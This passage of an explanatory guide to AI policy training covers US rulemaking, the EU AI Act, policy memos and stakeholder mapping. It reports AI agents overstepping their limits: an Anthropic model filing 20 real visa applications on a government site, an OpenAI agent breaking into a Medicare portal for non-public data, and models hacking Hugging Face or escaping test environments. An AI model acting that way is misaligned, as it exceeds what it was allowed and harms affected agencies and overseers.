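2. Anyone may send comments, often for 30 to 60 days.
3. The agency answers the important objections and publishes a final rule. For major rules, a White House office reviews the drafts.
4. Opponents can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers or ignored a serious problem.

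A 60-day comment period alone would take up a third of the 180 days Commerce has. Companies that expect to be covered will have lawyers ready to comment on every definition, but a university group may not hear about the proposal until the period is nearly over.

A recent case shows how much a definition can matter. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic disclosed in October. One of the company's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

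A good lawyer could argue either side of whether Moran's bill would have required Anthropic to report this. The model plainly did something nobody had asked for, but the bill refers to evading oversight, circumventing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access, and using a web form that is open to anyone may not count as any of these. The bill also exempts some behaviour that developers deliberately provoke in tests, but that exemption probably wouldn't apply, since the test wasn't designed to make the model file real applications. Commerce could settle the matter with a sentence in its rule. Writing that sentence and then looking for cases it gets wrong would be a good seminar exercise.

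An agency also needs money. Authorisation bills such as the NDAA set policy and permit spending, while appropriations bills provide the funds. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary, for example, that year's defence appropriations bill funds a 3.6% military pay rise, consistent with the NDAA. If Congress hasn't passed its appropriations bills by the start of the financial year on 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps spending near the old level and generally prevents agencies from starting new programmes. The American military spent the whole of the 2025 financial year under a continuing resolution, for the first time in its history, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

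Moran's bill contains no funding, so Commerce could receive an urgent report and be legally required to pass it on within 48 hours, but lack the staff to understand it. BlueDot has its participants look for this gap between authority and capacity, and a fellow on an appropriations committee could close it.

### Acting without Congress, and the role of the states

A president can act faster than Congress. After the visa incident became public, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, according to Hoefer, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of AI models. All this happened in October, more than three months after Moran's bill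 was introduced.

Fellows need to understand the limits of executive action. A president can direct federal agencies, but an agency generally can't fine a company unless Congress has given it that power. An executive order is also much easier to undo than a statute, because the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

Quick action by the White House may also weaken the case for a new law. At a House hearing on AI and cyberattacks on 2 December, members indicated that existing legislation might be enough, White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Supporters of a new law would have to show what the current arrangements miss, most obviously a company that decides to say nothing.

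States make law too, and California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier AI. Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would do so for three years. Even Moran's much narrower bill would bar states from disclosing the reports under their own public-records laws, or using them to regulate or take action against the developer. The purpose is to make companies less afraid to report, but a state official might see it as a way to hide evidence. A governor's adviser would want to find that clause before the governor endorsed the bill.

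### Two kinds of congressional staff

People who explain AI to Congress need to know which kind of aide they are talking to. A member's personal staff work on whatever the member needs, and for most of them AI is one of several subjects. Irwin found no House member who directly employed someone to work only on AI. Moran was hiring a fellow to work only on AI from 2027. Committee staff specialise more. They prepare briefings for the committee's members, which personal staff then interpret in light of their own member's priorities.

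Suppose a fellow wants to discuss the incident bill with both aides. The committee aide might ask whether the list of reportable events overlaps with existing cybersecurity rules, and would want exact wording for an amendment. The personal aide would want to know whether the member should cosponsor the bill, who in the district would object, and what to say if a reporter called that afternoon. A ten-page analysis of definitions would help the committee aide, but the personal aide might not read it.

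Committee jobs also depend on elections, because the majority party hires most of the staff. Irwin expected the Republicans to lose the House in November, which would let Democrats choose most of the House's few AI experts from January. A fellow who had spent a year building contacts on one committee could find that many of them had left.

### The European version

The EU Tech Policy Fellowship spent about 12 of its curriculum's 60 hours on EU institutions and policy-making, and about 12 more on cybersecurity. The institutional part covered the role of each institution, how to write a policy proposal, competition law, and the law-making process, with the AI Act as the main example. Participants also studied the "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow European rules elsewhere because one worldwide standard is cheaper than several. The case study was the GDPR, the EU's data protection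 law.

The AI Act is a good case to teach because it changed so much between proposal and adoption. In the EU, the European Commission normally proposes laws, since members of the European Parliament cannot introduce bills as members of Congress can. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, then each worked out their own changes.

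The original proposal for the EU's AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, members of the Parliament pressed for some, while the French, German and Italian governments resisted strict ones. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on the rules in December 2023 in closed meetings known as trilogues, where they also settled the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Responding to a public consultation in 2021 would not have helped someone who wanted to influence the threshold. They needed to know which officials were exchanging drafts in autumn 2023.

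Work on the rules continued after the vote. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A later voluntary code of practice set deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Technical standards bodies are supposed to fill in other parts of the law, but they fell behind schedule. A fellow placed at a standards body may therefore affect what companies do as much as one in the Parliament.

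Fellows at Talos, the programme's successor, spend only four to six months in their placements. Few will see a whole law made in that time, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. They are more likely to see one round of amendments or the drafting of one piece of guidance.

### Courses for people outside Washington and Brussels

Participants in Cecil Abungu's seminar in Nairobi read the text of the law. The seminar has no set jurisdiction, but Abungu warns that most references will be to the United States and the EU. One week's required reading is several articles of the AI Act that deal with information. Some specify what a developer must document, others let the Commission demand documents or test a model, and another protects trade secrets. Participants have to weigh a regulator's need for information against a company's need for secrecy, the same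 trade-off behind the confidentiality clauses in Moran's bill.

Abungu tells people without legal training not to worry, because the classes focus more on the reasoning behind a rule than on its technicalities. He also asks everyone to read the material before asking an AI system for a summary. This is sensible advice for statutes, because a summary may omit an important cross-reference.

The seminar also covers how courts make law, which most of these courses leave out. In the week on liability, participants read about a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The ruling didn't require an AI law, so a participant from a country without one can see that existing law may already offer a remedy.

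A Canadian course on AI policy spends less time on procedure and more on why policy changes. One unit, with about 45 minutes of core material, compares insiders, who persuade officials in private, with outsiders, who use protest and public pressure. A podcast episode in the unit introduces "punctuated equilibrium", the theory that policy stays much the same for long periods and then shifts suddenly. Participants also read part of Charlie Harrison's study of what protests against genetically modified crops might teach campaigners for an AI pause, and an essay by Anton Leicht on the political limits facing AI safety advocates in early 2025. They then consider what someone gives up by trying to be both an insider and an outsider, since an activist who publicly denounces a minister may find it harder to get a meeting.

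For further reading, the course suggests three chapters of Donald Savoie's *Governing from the Centre*, which argues that power in Canada is concentrated around the prime minister. It also suggests an essay on "Secret Congress", the idea that American lawmakers cooperate best on subjects that attract little publicity. The organisers add that this approach relies on unusual features of American politics and may not work in Canada.

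More courses should include warnings like that one. BlueDot's examples are mostly American, but student groups in many countries use its materials. Some of what participants learn will transfer, such as the habit of asking who can block a proposal, but much of the detail won't. A Canadian government with a majority can normally pass its own bills, so an adviser in Ottawa needs to convince a minister or the prime minister's office and has little use for a list of committee chairs. The EU has no annual defence bill to which a member of the European Parliament could attach an AI measure. A group outside the United States could keep BlueDot's exercise of mapping institutions but replace the readings with two or three local laws and an account of how each passed.

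### What people learn only on the job

Seminars can explain that timing matters in lawmaking, but they can't easily teach people to judge it. Moran introduced his bill about a month before the Hugging Face incident became public, so he had a finished text when other members were looking for one. He could not have known the incident was coming, but people who work in a legislature learn to keep drafts ready for such moments. They also learn to notice when a committee chair starts asking about a subject they ignored a few months earlier.

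Informal power is just as hard to put in a syllabus. A newcomer can't learn from the rules of Congress whose approval the leaders will seek before they add a chip bill to the defence package, or which aide can get a paragraph in front of that person. When Moran's office announced his bill, it also published statements of support from the heads of two advocacy groups, so somebody had shown them the proposal and collected their quotations beforehand. Such work takes up much of an aide's week but doesn't appear in a bill's official record.

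Placements are also narrow, because each fellow sees one office at a time. A fellow could spend a year working on technology policy for the House's China committee, which has hosted Horizon fellows, and never see it hold a markup, because it doesn't have the power to. A think-tank fellow may see Congress only as a visitor. A seminar can fill some of these gaps by staging a 40-minute markup in which one participant acts as the chair, another sponsors the bill and the rest offer amendments.

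## Teaching policy writing and work with stakeholders

Once fellows know whose approval a proposal needs, they still have to get that person to read it. Ministers and legislators skim most of what reaches them, and their aides screen out much else. Policy courses therefore teach several short forms of writing and speaking, each for a different audience.

| Form | Reader | Usual length | Purpose |
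|---|---|---|---|
| Policy memo | One official or legislator with a decision to make | 1–2 pages | Recommend what to decide |
| Policy brief | Aides, officials and journalists who follow the subject | 4–8 pages | Explain a problem and compare responses |
| Public comment | Agency staff who are drafting a rule | A few pages, often in answer to the agency's questions | Change the text of the rule |
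| Op-ed | Newspaper readers, including politicians | 600–800 words | Win support for one argument |
| Oral briefing | An official or a small group | 5–20 minutes, with questions | Help them decide, or prepare them for a meeting |

These lengths are rough because they vary by office. A student group might learn most from writing a public comment, because its members would have a real reader and deadline.

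Briefings need separate practice because the listener can interrupt. Someone who has prepared a ten-minute briefing may get only two minutes, so the recommendation has to come in the first sentence or so.

### How a memo differs from an essay

At Stanford, Persily and colleagues assigned a philosophy paper and a policy memo in autumn 2025, each worth 30% of the grade for most students. The philosophy paper had to be 3,000 to 3,500 words and argue about what is right or desirable. Four weeks later, groups of up to three students handed in the memo.

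A memo writer has to tell a minister what to do, often within days. If the evidence is weak, the writer should admit it and still recommend something, even if only to wait for a particular report. Someone writing an essay on incident reporting might instead ask whether a company has a moral duty to warn people its AI system may have harmed, and can spend three pages on one objection and conclude that the question is still open.

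The choice of material also depends on the reader. A student earns marks from a professor for explaining what a frontier model is, but a minister for technology has heard that explanation many times. A memo writer also needs to address the objection that the minister's colleagues will raise, even if another would make a more interesting essay.

Stanford's order makes sense because students have to work out what they value before they recommend anything. Writing the memo in a group is also realistic, since several offices may edit a government memo before a minister sees it. Law students had to work on the memo too, but only on a pass-fail basis, and their grade came from a research paper of at least 25 pages. That gave them the least reason to polish the memo, even though many of them will probably write for officials one day.

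Participants in Deep Dive, the European follow-up course, can spend more than three weeks on the capstone if needed. The organisers recommend a weekly call with each participant but let people work in their own time. The trial run produced student papers that the organisers considered original. A paper gives participants room to investigate a question properly, though few officials will read one. Adding a half-page memo to each paper would take an afternoon and show whether the research leads to a decision someone could make.

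Fellows at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, work directly on policy proposals. The federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that its latest AI safety fellows, chosen from 3,700 applicants, were announced in October. The federation calls the programme a "policy entrepreneurship" fellowship, after people who develop an idea and keep promoting it until a government adopts it. The fellows' subjects include testing AI models for government use, biosecurity, and the workforce needed to keep AI safe. Proposals on each subject need a different reader, since an official who buys software, for example, can require tests in a contract but can't do much about a national shortage of safety engineers.

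The federation also runs the Day One Project, which publishes policy memos. These memos usually describe a problem and an opportunity, set out a plan of action, and end with frequently asked questions, where writers can answer objections.

### A worked example: the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

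Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learnt of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

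OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The government then took nine days to inform its top officials. A reporting deadline would mainly shorten the delay between OpenAI finding the breach and reporting it.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound" reporting. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also promised a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly". Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, expects the government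 to legislate national AI standards in early 2027. A memo can help whoever has to decide how many hours "rapidly" means.

> This memo is a constructed example and was never sent.
>
> To: Minister for Cybersecurity and Home Affairs
>
> Subject: How quickly AI developers should report security incidents
>
> Recommendation: I recommend that you ask the Prime Minister to put a 72-hour reporting deadline in the AI standards bill. The 72 hours should start when a developer has good reason to believe that its AI entered an Australian system without permission. Reports should go to one contact point with staff on duty day and night.
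>
> Reason: OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but told Services Australia only on 10 September, by email to a public inbox. A deadline would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.
>
> Authority: Parliament must create the duty. You can propose it to the Prime Minister, whose department houses the Office of AI.
>
> Options:
>
> (a) Requiring "rapid" notice, without a number, is flexible, but companies will dispute what it means.
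>
> (b) Requiring notice within 72 hours (recommended) would give companies the same time they already have to report a ransomware payment.
>
> (c) Requiring notice within 24 hours would let agencies hear sooner but cause more false alarms.
>
> Cost: The contact point would need staff on call at all hours. Your department should estimate the cost before Cabinet decides. Using an existing 24-hour centre should be cheaper than opening a new one.
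>
> Strongest objection: Reporting takes security staff away from stopping the attack. The first report should therefore need only four facts: what happened, to which system, whether it is continuing, and whom to call. A full report could follow within 14 days.

The recommendation comes first because the minister may not read any further. It includes when the deadline starts to run, since a company could otherwise say for weeks that it was still checking. It also includes the contact point, because even a prompt email can go unread if it is sent to the wrong inbox.

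The exact number of hours matters less than it seems. The table compares the constructed memo's deadline with two others, assuming all three periods began on 12 August.

| Deadline | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in the memo | 15 August |
| Seven days, as in Moran's bill in the US Congress | 19 August |
| 15 days, the longest in the EU's code of practice | 27 August |
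| No fixed deadline (what happened) | 10 September |

Under any of the three, the news would have arrived at least two weeks earlier. A fellow who learns that the minister prefers seven days can therefore accept that number, but should insist on a clear rule for when the count starts.

The memo also presents the minister with only one decision. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists several other duties the government has proposed for developers, including risk assessments and outside evaluation of models. A half-page on all of them would give the minister nothing definite to agree to.

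The line on authority keeps the minister from promising what only Parliament can do. The writer also has to consider whom the law would cover. Neely describes the government's first proposals as safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier AI. Conditions on training in Australia might not cover an agent that a company trained abroad, so the memo ties the duty to the Australian system that the AI entered.

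The precedent in option (b) needed checking. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) refers to new Australian laws that make firms disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. But according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the 72-hour rule in the Cyber Security Act 2024 covers ransomware and extortion payments, so it doesn't apply to a company that suffers a break-in but pays nobody. The minister's department receives the payment reports, so its staff would spot the mistake at once and might trust the rest of the memo less.

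Option (a) is there because it is close to what the government has announced. Students often put two absurd options beside the one they want, and an experienced reader notices. The cost line has no figure because the writer doesn't have one, and an invented number would be worse than a request for an estimate.

The objection comes from *A harder target*, an essay on Australian cyber policy. According to the essay, Home Affairs conceded in a review that compliance reporting draws scarce cyber staff away from incident response. That is the minister's own department, so he has probably heard the argument already. A finance minister would be more likely to ask why the government should pay for the contact point, so a memo to him or her should answer that question instead.

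The fellow can use the same argument in the other forms. A public comment would give the exact words to replace "rapidly" and explain each word. An op-ed might open with the four weeks when OpenAI knew of the breach but the Australian government did not. In a briefing, the fellow could say, "Put 72 hours in the bill, and give companies one number to call," and then wait for questions.

### Who decides, who can block, who is affected

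A good memo can still fail because its writer spoke to only one office. BlueDot's participants practise mapping institutions, but a fellow with a real proposal also has to identify individual people and what they want. The fellow starts by listing who makes the decision, who can block or hinder it, and who will be affected by it.

For the Australian deadline, the lists might look like this:

| Person or body | Role | What the public record suggests | What to find out |
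|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and PM&C | Decide what the government proposes | Albanese wants faster disclosure | Whether the bill will give a number of hours |
| Tony Burke, Minister for Cybersecurity and Home Affairs | Can back or resist the idea in Cabinet | Wants criminal law to cover what AI agents do | Whether his department could run the contact point |
| Senators outside the governing party | Can amend the bill or vote it down | Senator Fatima Payman asked for the emails on the breach | Who would support a fixed deadline |
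| OpenAI and Anthropic | Must comply, and can lobby | Both have partners with data centres awaiting approval | How soon their security teams could send four facts |
| The US government | Can threaten retaliation | Has objected to Australian rules for technology companies | Whether it minds reporting duties as much as rules on content |
| Services Australia | Would receive or act on some reports | Needed days to confirm the flaw | What was missing from OpenAI's email |
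| People who use Medicare | Affected, but seldom in the room | Their records were apparently safe this time | What patients' groups would want to know, and when |

The entries in the third column are only clues. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the prime minister complains that OpenAI took too long, but he might still dislike fixed deadlines. Views also differ within organisations. OpenAI's security staff might welcome a single address for reports while its lawyers worry about penalties, so the fellow has to ask both.

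Some stakeholders have no say over the bill but have power over someone who does. The state of New South Wales doesn't vote on federal law, but its planning authorities must approve the Sydney data centre that OpenAI wants to build with a local partner. The Straits Times quotes Abigail Boyd, who chairs a state inquiry into data centres, as saying that the state "absolutely needs to consider" AI's social harms when it decides. A company waiting for that approval may be more willing to accept a reporting rule.

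The public record also points to possible allies. In November, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked who would have the skills to investigate serious AI incidents. Its question about staff is close to the memo's line on cost, so an early meeting with the society would be sensible. But the society did not endorse a 72-hour deadline by asking this, and a fellow who said it had would lose an ally.

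Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told The Straits Times that the government either doesn't expect an American backlash or has decided that voters' worries about AI outweigh it. Johanna Weaver, a former Australian cyber negotiator at the UN, considered the US response uncertain. In the memo, the US response matters mostly for choosing between options. A deadline that companies already face elsewhere is harder to attack as a special burden on American firms, so a version of the memo for the trade minister should mention California and the EU.

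### Asking for a meeting and following up

A fellow could start with the official who would have to run the contact point, because that person knows what would go wrong. The request should be short enough to read on a phone:

> This is a constructed example.
>
> Subject: 20 minutes on reporting deadlines for AI incidents
>
> I am a policy fellow working on how soon AI developers should report security incidents. The government has said "rapidly". I attach a half-page proposal for 72 hours and would like to know what would make it hard for your team to run. Could we speak for 20 minutes in the week of 14 December? I can call at any time that suits you.

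The fellow says in the request what they want to learn, which gives the official a reason to reply. A request for general "views on AI" would be harder to answer and less informative. The email also leaves out the fellow's opinions on human extinction, since the proposal doesn't depend on them.

Before the meeting, the fellow should choose one thing to ask for and prepare two or three questions. For this official, the most useful question might be what the person on duty would do with a report that arrived at three in the morning. If it would wait until nine, the contact point needs more than a telephone number. During the meeting, the fellow should listen for the name of the colleague who has to agree, since officials often mention it.

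On the day of the meeting, the fellow sends the official a thank-you note with a line on what each person promised and anything the official asked for. If, for example, the official explained that the department couldn't staff a night desk but another agency already had one, the fellow would revise the memo and send it to the official before anyone else, both to check that it's right and as a courtesy. The fellow should write again only when there is news, such as a draft of the bill.

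Officials also dislike surprises. In the emails about the Medicare breach, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. A fellow planning an op-ed on the same subject should tell the office beforehand, even if the op-ed is friendly.

### Role-play, and what one game can teach

Such meetings are hard to practise alone because a real official can change the subject. In a role-play, one participant might present the Medicare memo while others play a minister with five minutes to spare, a finance official who objects to any new spending, and a lawyer for an AI company. Each player gets a private instruction, such as "you will accept seven days but not 72 hours", which the presenter has to discover by asking questions. Participants then swap roles, and someone who has just played the lawyer will probably write a better paragraph on what companies fear.

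Larger games let participants see how decisions affect one another. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build very advanced AI. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Nineteen were for university courses, other training courses and student groups, and the rest included games for think tanks, AI companies and insurers. Games usually had eight to 12 players, except at conferences.

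Two of the four teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies. A turn works like this:

1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, in its own words, and decides which AI research to pay for. It may keep either choice secret.
2. All the teams commit before they know what the others have chosen.
3. The facilitator works out the results together, taking account of each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Some results depend on dice.
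4. New AI technologies become available, and some of them create problems that the teams can try to reduce.

The limit of two actions forces a government team to choose between, say, dealing with disinformation and preparing for more powerful AI. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll decides whether it is safe, though safety work earlier in the game can improve the odds.

The facilitators saw government teams react to problems after they appeared, seldom with inventive policies. Company teams often told governments how much they cared about safety while putting most of their research into capability until late in the game. Teams lied frequently. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but when the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it was complying, usually at least one was not. Players on the Chinese government and Chinese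 company teams often planned together as one team, although nobody had told them to.

In the study, players in the same room were more engaged and creative than players online, who were distracted by emails. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) add that even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, a difficulty relevant to anyone who will have to write for both parties.

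The paper reports what players did, but it doesn't measure what they learned. It didn't test their knowledge, or how well they could advise anyone, before and after a game, and it left the players' own evaluations to later work. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and co-wrote the paper. They compared notes over the years, so their impressions aren't independent, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

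The facilitators noticed that later players portrayed governments and companies more confidently and arrived knowing more about AI risk. Their confidence may have come from that knowledge, or from two years of news about ChatGPT, rather than from the game. Most groups heard of the game by word of mouth, so the players were also unusually interested in the subject.

Even the lesson that governments fall behind comes partly from the rules, because the designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. A player who comes away convinced that governments are always too slow has learned something about the designers' beliefs, but the game isn't new evidence that those beliefs are true. A good facilitator would explain this in the discussion afterwards and ask which rules would have to change for governments to do better.

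A seminar can use the game's secret compliance check on its own. In the Medicare case, the facilitator could take the company's player aside and explain that an agent has broken into a hospital's website, nobody else knows, and a big contract depends on next week's news. The player decides whether to report it, first under a duty to notify "rapidly" and then under a 72-hour deadline with a fine. If the deadline doesn't change the player's choice, the group should discuss how anyone else would find out about the break-in.

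### AI tools in coursework

Current AI models can write a tidy half-page memo in less than a minute, which changes the purpose of writing assignments. At Stanford, Persily and colleagues let students use AI tools for any assignment, provided that they explain how in a separate document of no more than a page. Students fail the whole course if any work they submit contains a "hallucination", an invented fact or source. This rule teaches them to check an AI draft line by line, and it is close to the standard in government, where one false citation can end an adviser's credibility.

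In Nairobi, Abungu worries more about reading than about writing, and so advises participants not to start with an AI summary. But Abungu encourages them to stop often and look up terms they don't understand, for example by asking an AI system to explain them. They should form their own opinions while reading and afterwards. The three research classes at the end of the course each include a discussion of how AI can help, from choosing a question to writing up and promoting the result.

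The coverage of the Medicare breach supports the advice about summaries. The Straits Times printed an AI-generated summary above its article. The summary mentions possible new laws, data centres and relations with the United States, but leaves out OpenAI's statement that it learnt of the breach only in August. A reader deciding whether companies need a reporting deadline needs that date to separate the time OpenAI took to notice the breach from the time it took to tell anyone. The summary is accurate, but it was generated without knowledge of what the reader would use it for, and a student who hasn't read the article doesn't yet know that either.

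Students who ask a model for a memo on incident reporting will get a reasonable list of options, but they may never have to work out which minister can act or which objection that minister has already heard. Those are the parts of the exercise that prepare them for the job. It makes sense for students to write the recommendation and the objection unaided, then ask the model to attack them as a company lawyer or a treasury official would, and to cut the text to half a page. They still have to check that the cuts haven't removed a condition, such as when the 72-hour reporting period begins.

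Fellows in government offices have to be stricter, because a draft bill or notes from a private meeting may be confidential. They should find out which tools the office has approved before pasting in anything that isn't public.

Teachers can no longer tell much from a polished memo alone. It would help to have each student defend their memo aloud for five minutes, answering simple questions. A student who wrote the Medicare memo should be able to explain why the clock starts when it does and what the minister should do if the prime minister says no.

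## Existential-risk framing and credibility in mainstream technology policy

A student who defends the Medicare memo aloud should also be ready for an unrelated question, "Do you think AI is going to kill us all?" Courses that assign readings on human extinction will produce some people who believe it will, and they disagree about whether to tell an official so.

Their argument often treats three separate questions as one. The first is whether AI could cause human extinction, which depends on the technology and how people will use it. The second is which words get an official to listen, a political question whose answer might be the same even if the danger were imaginary. The third is whether donors shape what fellows think, which is a question about institutions. Neither a billionaire's funding of warnings about extinction nor their success in persuading a hundred legislators shows whether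 the warnings are true.

Experts disagree sharply about whether AI poses an existential risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that catastrophe is impossible, while another replied that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". A seminar won't settle this disagreement, but it can keep participants from using an answer to one question as evidence on another.

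### How programmes describe themselves

Harvard's AISST says that its fellowship introduces students to "risks from advanced AI". Three of its four sample questions start from a danger. They cover the risks of misuse and misalignment, how regulators could audit models for dangerous capabilities, and how special hardware could keep powerful AI from malicious or irresponsible people. The fourth is about how fast AI will progress.

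Horizon chose very different words for a three-day event in Washington in August 2026, which it ran with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists seven topics:

- federal research funding and innovation policy
- national security
- global competition, export controls and China
- cybersecurity
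- government use of AI
- jobs
- free speech and child protection online

The list doesn't contain the word "risk" or "extinction". A session on national security could still cover AI-assisted bioweapons or loss of control, so the list may be a better guide to whom the organisers hope to attract than to what speakers say. The organisers promised meetings with people from the administration, Congress and think tanks, many of whom deal with export controls or cybersecurity every week. The foundation also runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which some people join after the workshop. Applicants can infer the programme's politics from its name, but not which dangers it takes seriously.

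### Saying "extinction" out loud

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its adviser García Martínez (2026) describes 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 with parliamentarians in person. ControlAI asked the parliamentarians to support a public statement that begins with the fact that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority.

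The first MPs and staff to see the statement told ControlAI that nobody would sign it with the word "extinction" in it. Over 100 parliamentarians have since signed. The first ten were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues and the campaign spread more easily. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reported that one in three of the lawmakers briefed had signed. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the later rate at about one in two.

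García Martínez hands lawmakers the list of people who signed the 2023 expert statement on extinction risk from AI, rather than opening a meeting by asserting that AI could kill everyone. A lawmaker would respond to that assertion with "How so?", and an adviser from a small nonprofit has little authority to answer. Some parliamentarians object that executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. García Martínez replies that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed too, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly.

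MIRI, whose treaty proposal BlueDot assigns, is blunter. Its chief executive, Bourgon, told a Senate forum in December 2023 that human extinction was "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to align it. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier development and believes nothing less will be enough (MIRI, 2024), so softening its message to win a weaker law would still be a failure by its own standard.

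In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares adds the psychological argument that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat the belief as shameful. They also become suspicious when someone describes an enormous danger and then asks for an annual report. Soares applies this to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, having advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill in 2024, one drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

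ControlAI's results refute the prediction that nobody would sign, but they don't show that "extinction" worked better than a milder word, because ControlAI did not try a second statement on a similar group. The statement is also fairly easy to sign because it attributes the extinction claim to experts, mentions national security, and calls for binding regulation rather than a ban. Andrea describes the signatories as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence "as a national security threat", so even ControlAI relies partly on the language of security.

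Soares's evidence has a similar limit. Soares and a co-author asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book on extinction from AI, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it in private would not do so publicly. Fellows need to know which kind of support a proposal requires, because private sympathy may be enough to get a meeting, but passing a bill requires legislators to vote for it publicly.

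### Talking about security and incidents

Many advocates prefer to start from problems that officials already handle. Beall (2025) told the House's China committee in June that the United States was in two races with China, the familiar contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and a race towards superintelligence. A member who came to hear about China could follow the argument without first accepting any claim about extinction. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi as saying at a hearing of the same committee that, whether AI is American or Chinese, "it should not be released until we know it's safe".

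Representative Ted Lieu, who had earlier been "freaked out" by frontier models, says in Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that being scared of them is no basis for a law. He wants to know which specific harm a law would prevent.

By September 2026, Lieu had an example to cite when he and nine other representatives, three of them Republicans, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that they asked for a focus on critical infrastructure and the financial system. They cited models that had escaped their testing environments, and said that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the same attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel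 US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

This approach lets people agree on a measure without agreeing about the future. A Republican who thinks extinction is science fiction and a Democrat who worries about it can both vote for an incident-reporting law. Cybersecurity already has committees, budgets and agencies, and nobody disputes that the Hugging Face attack happened.

But an incident mostly justifies measures proportionate to it. Someone who wants to halt frontier development will struggle to justify that by citing a break-in at a statistics portal. A year without incidents would also weaken the case, even if the models had become more dangerous. The ten representatives tried to address this by calling the incidents "warning shots" and urging Congress to act "before true catastrophes occur".

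In practice, lawmakers discuss existential risk alongside mainstream technology policy. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April at which one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and another about fake pornography. A third feared that an AI system might refuse on "moral" grounds to let the military use lethal force. The conversation then turned to existential risk without prompting from a campaigner.

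### Putting present harms first

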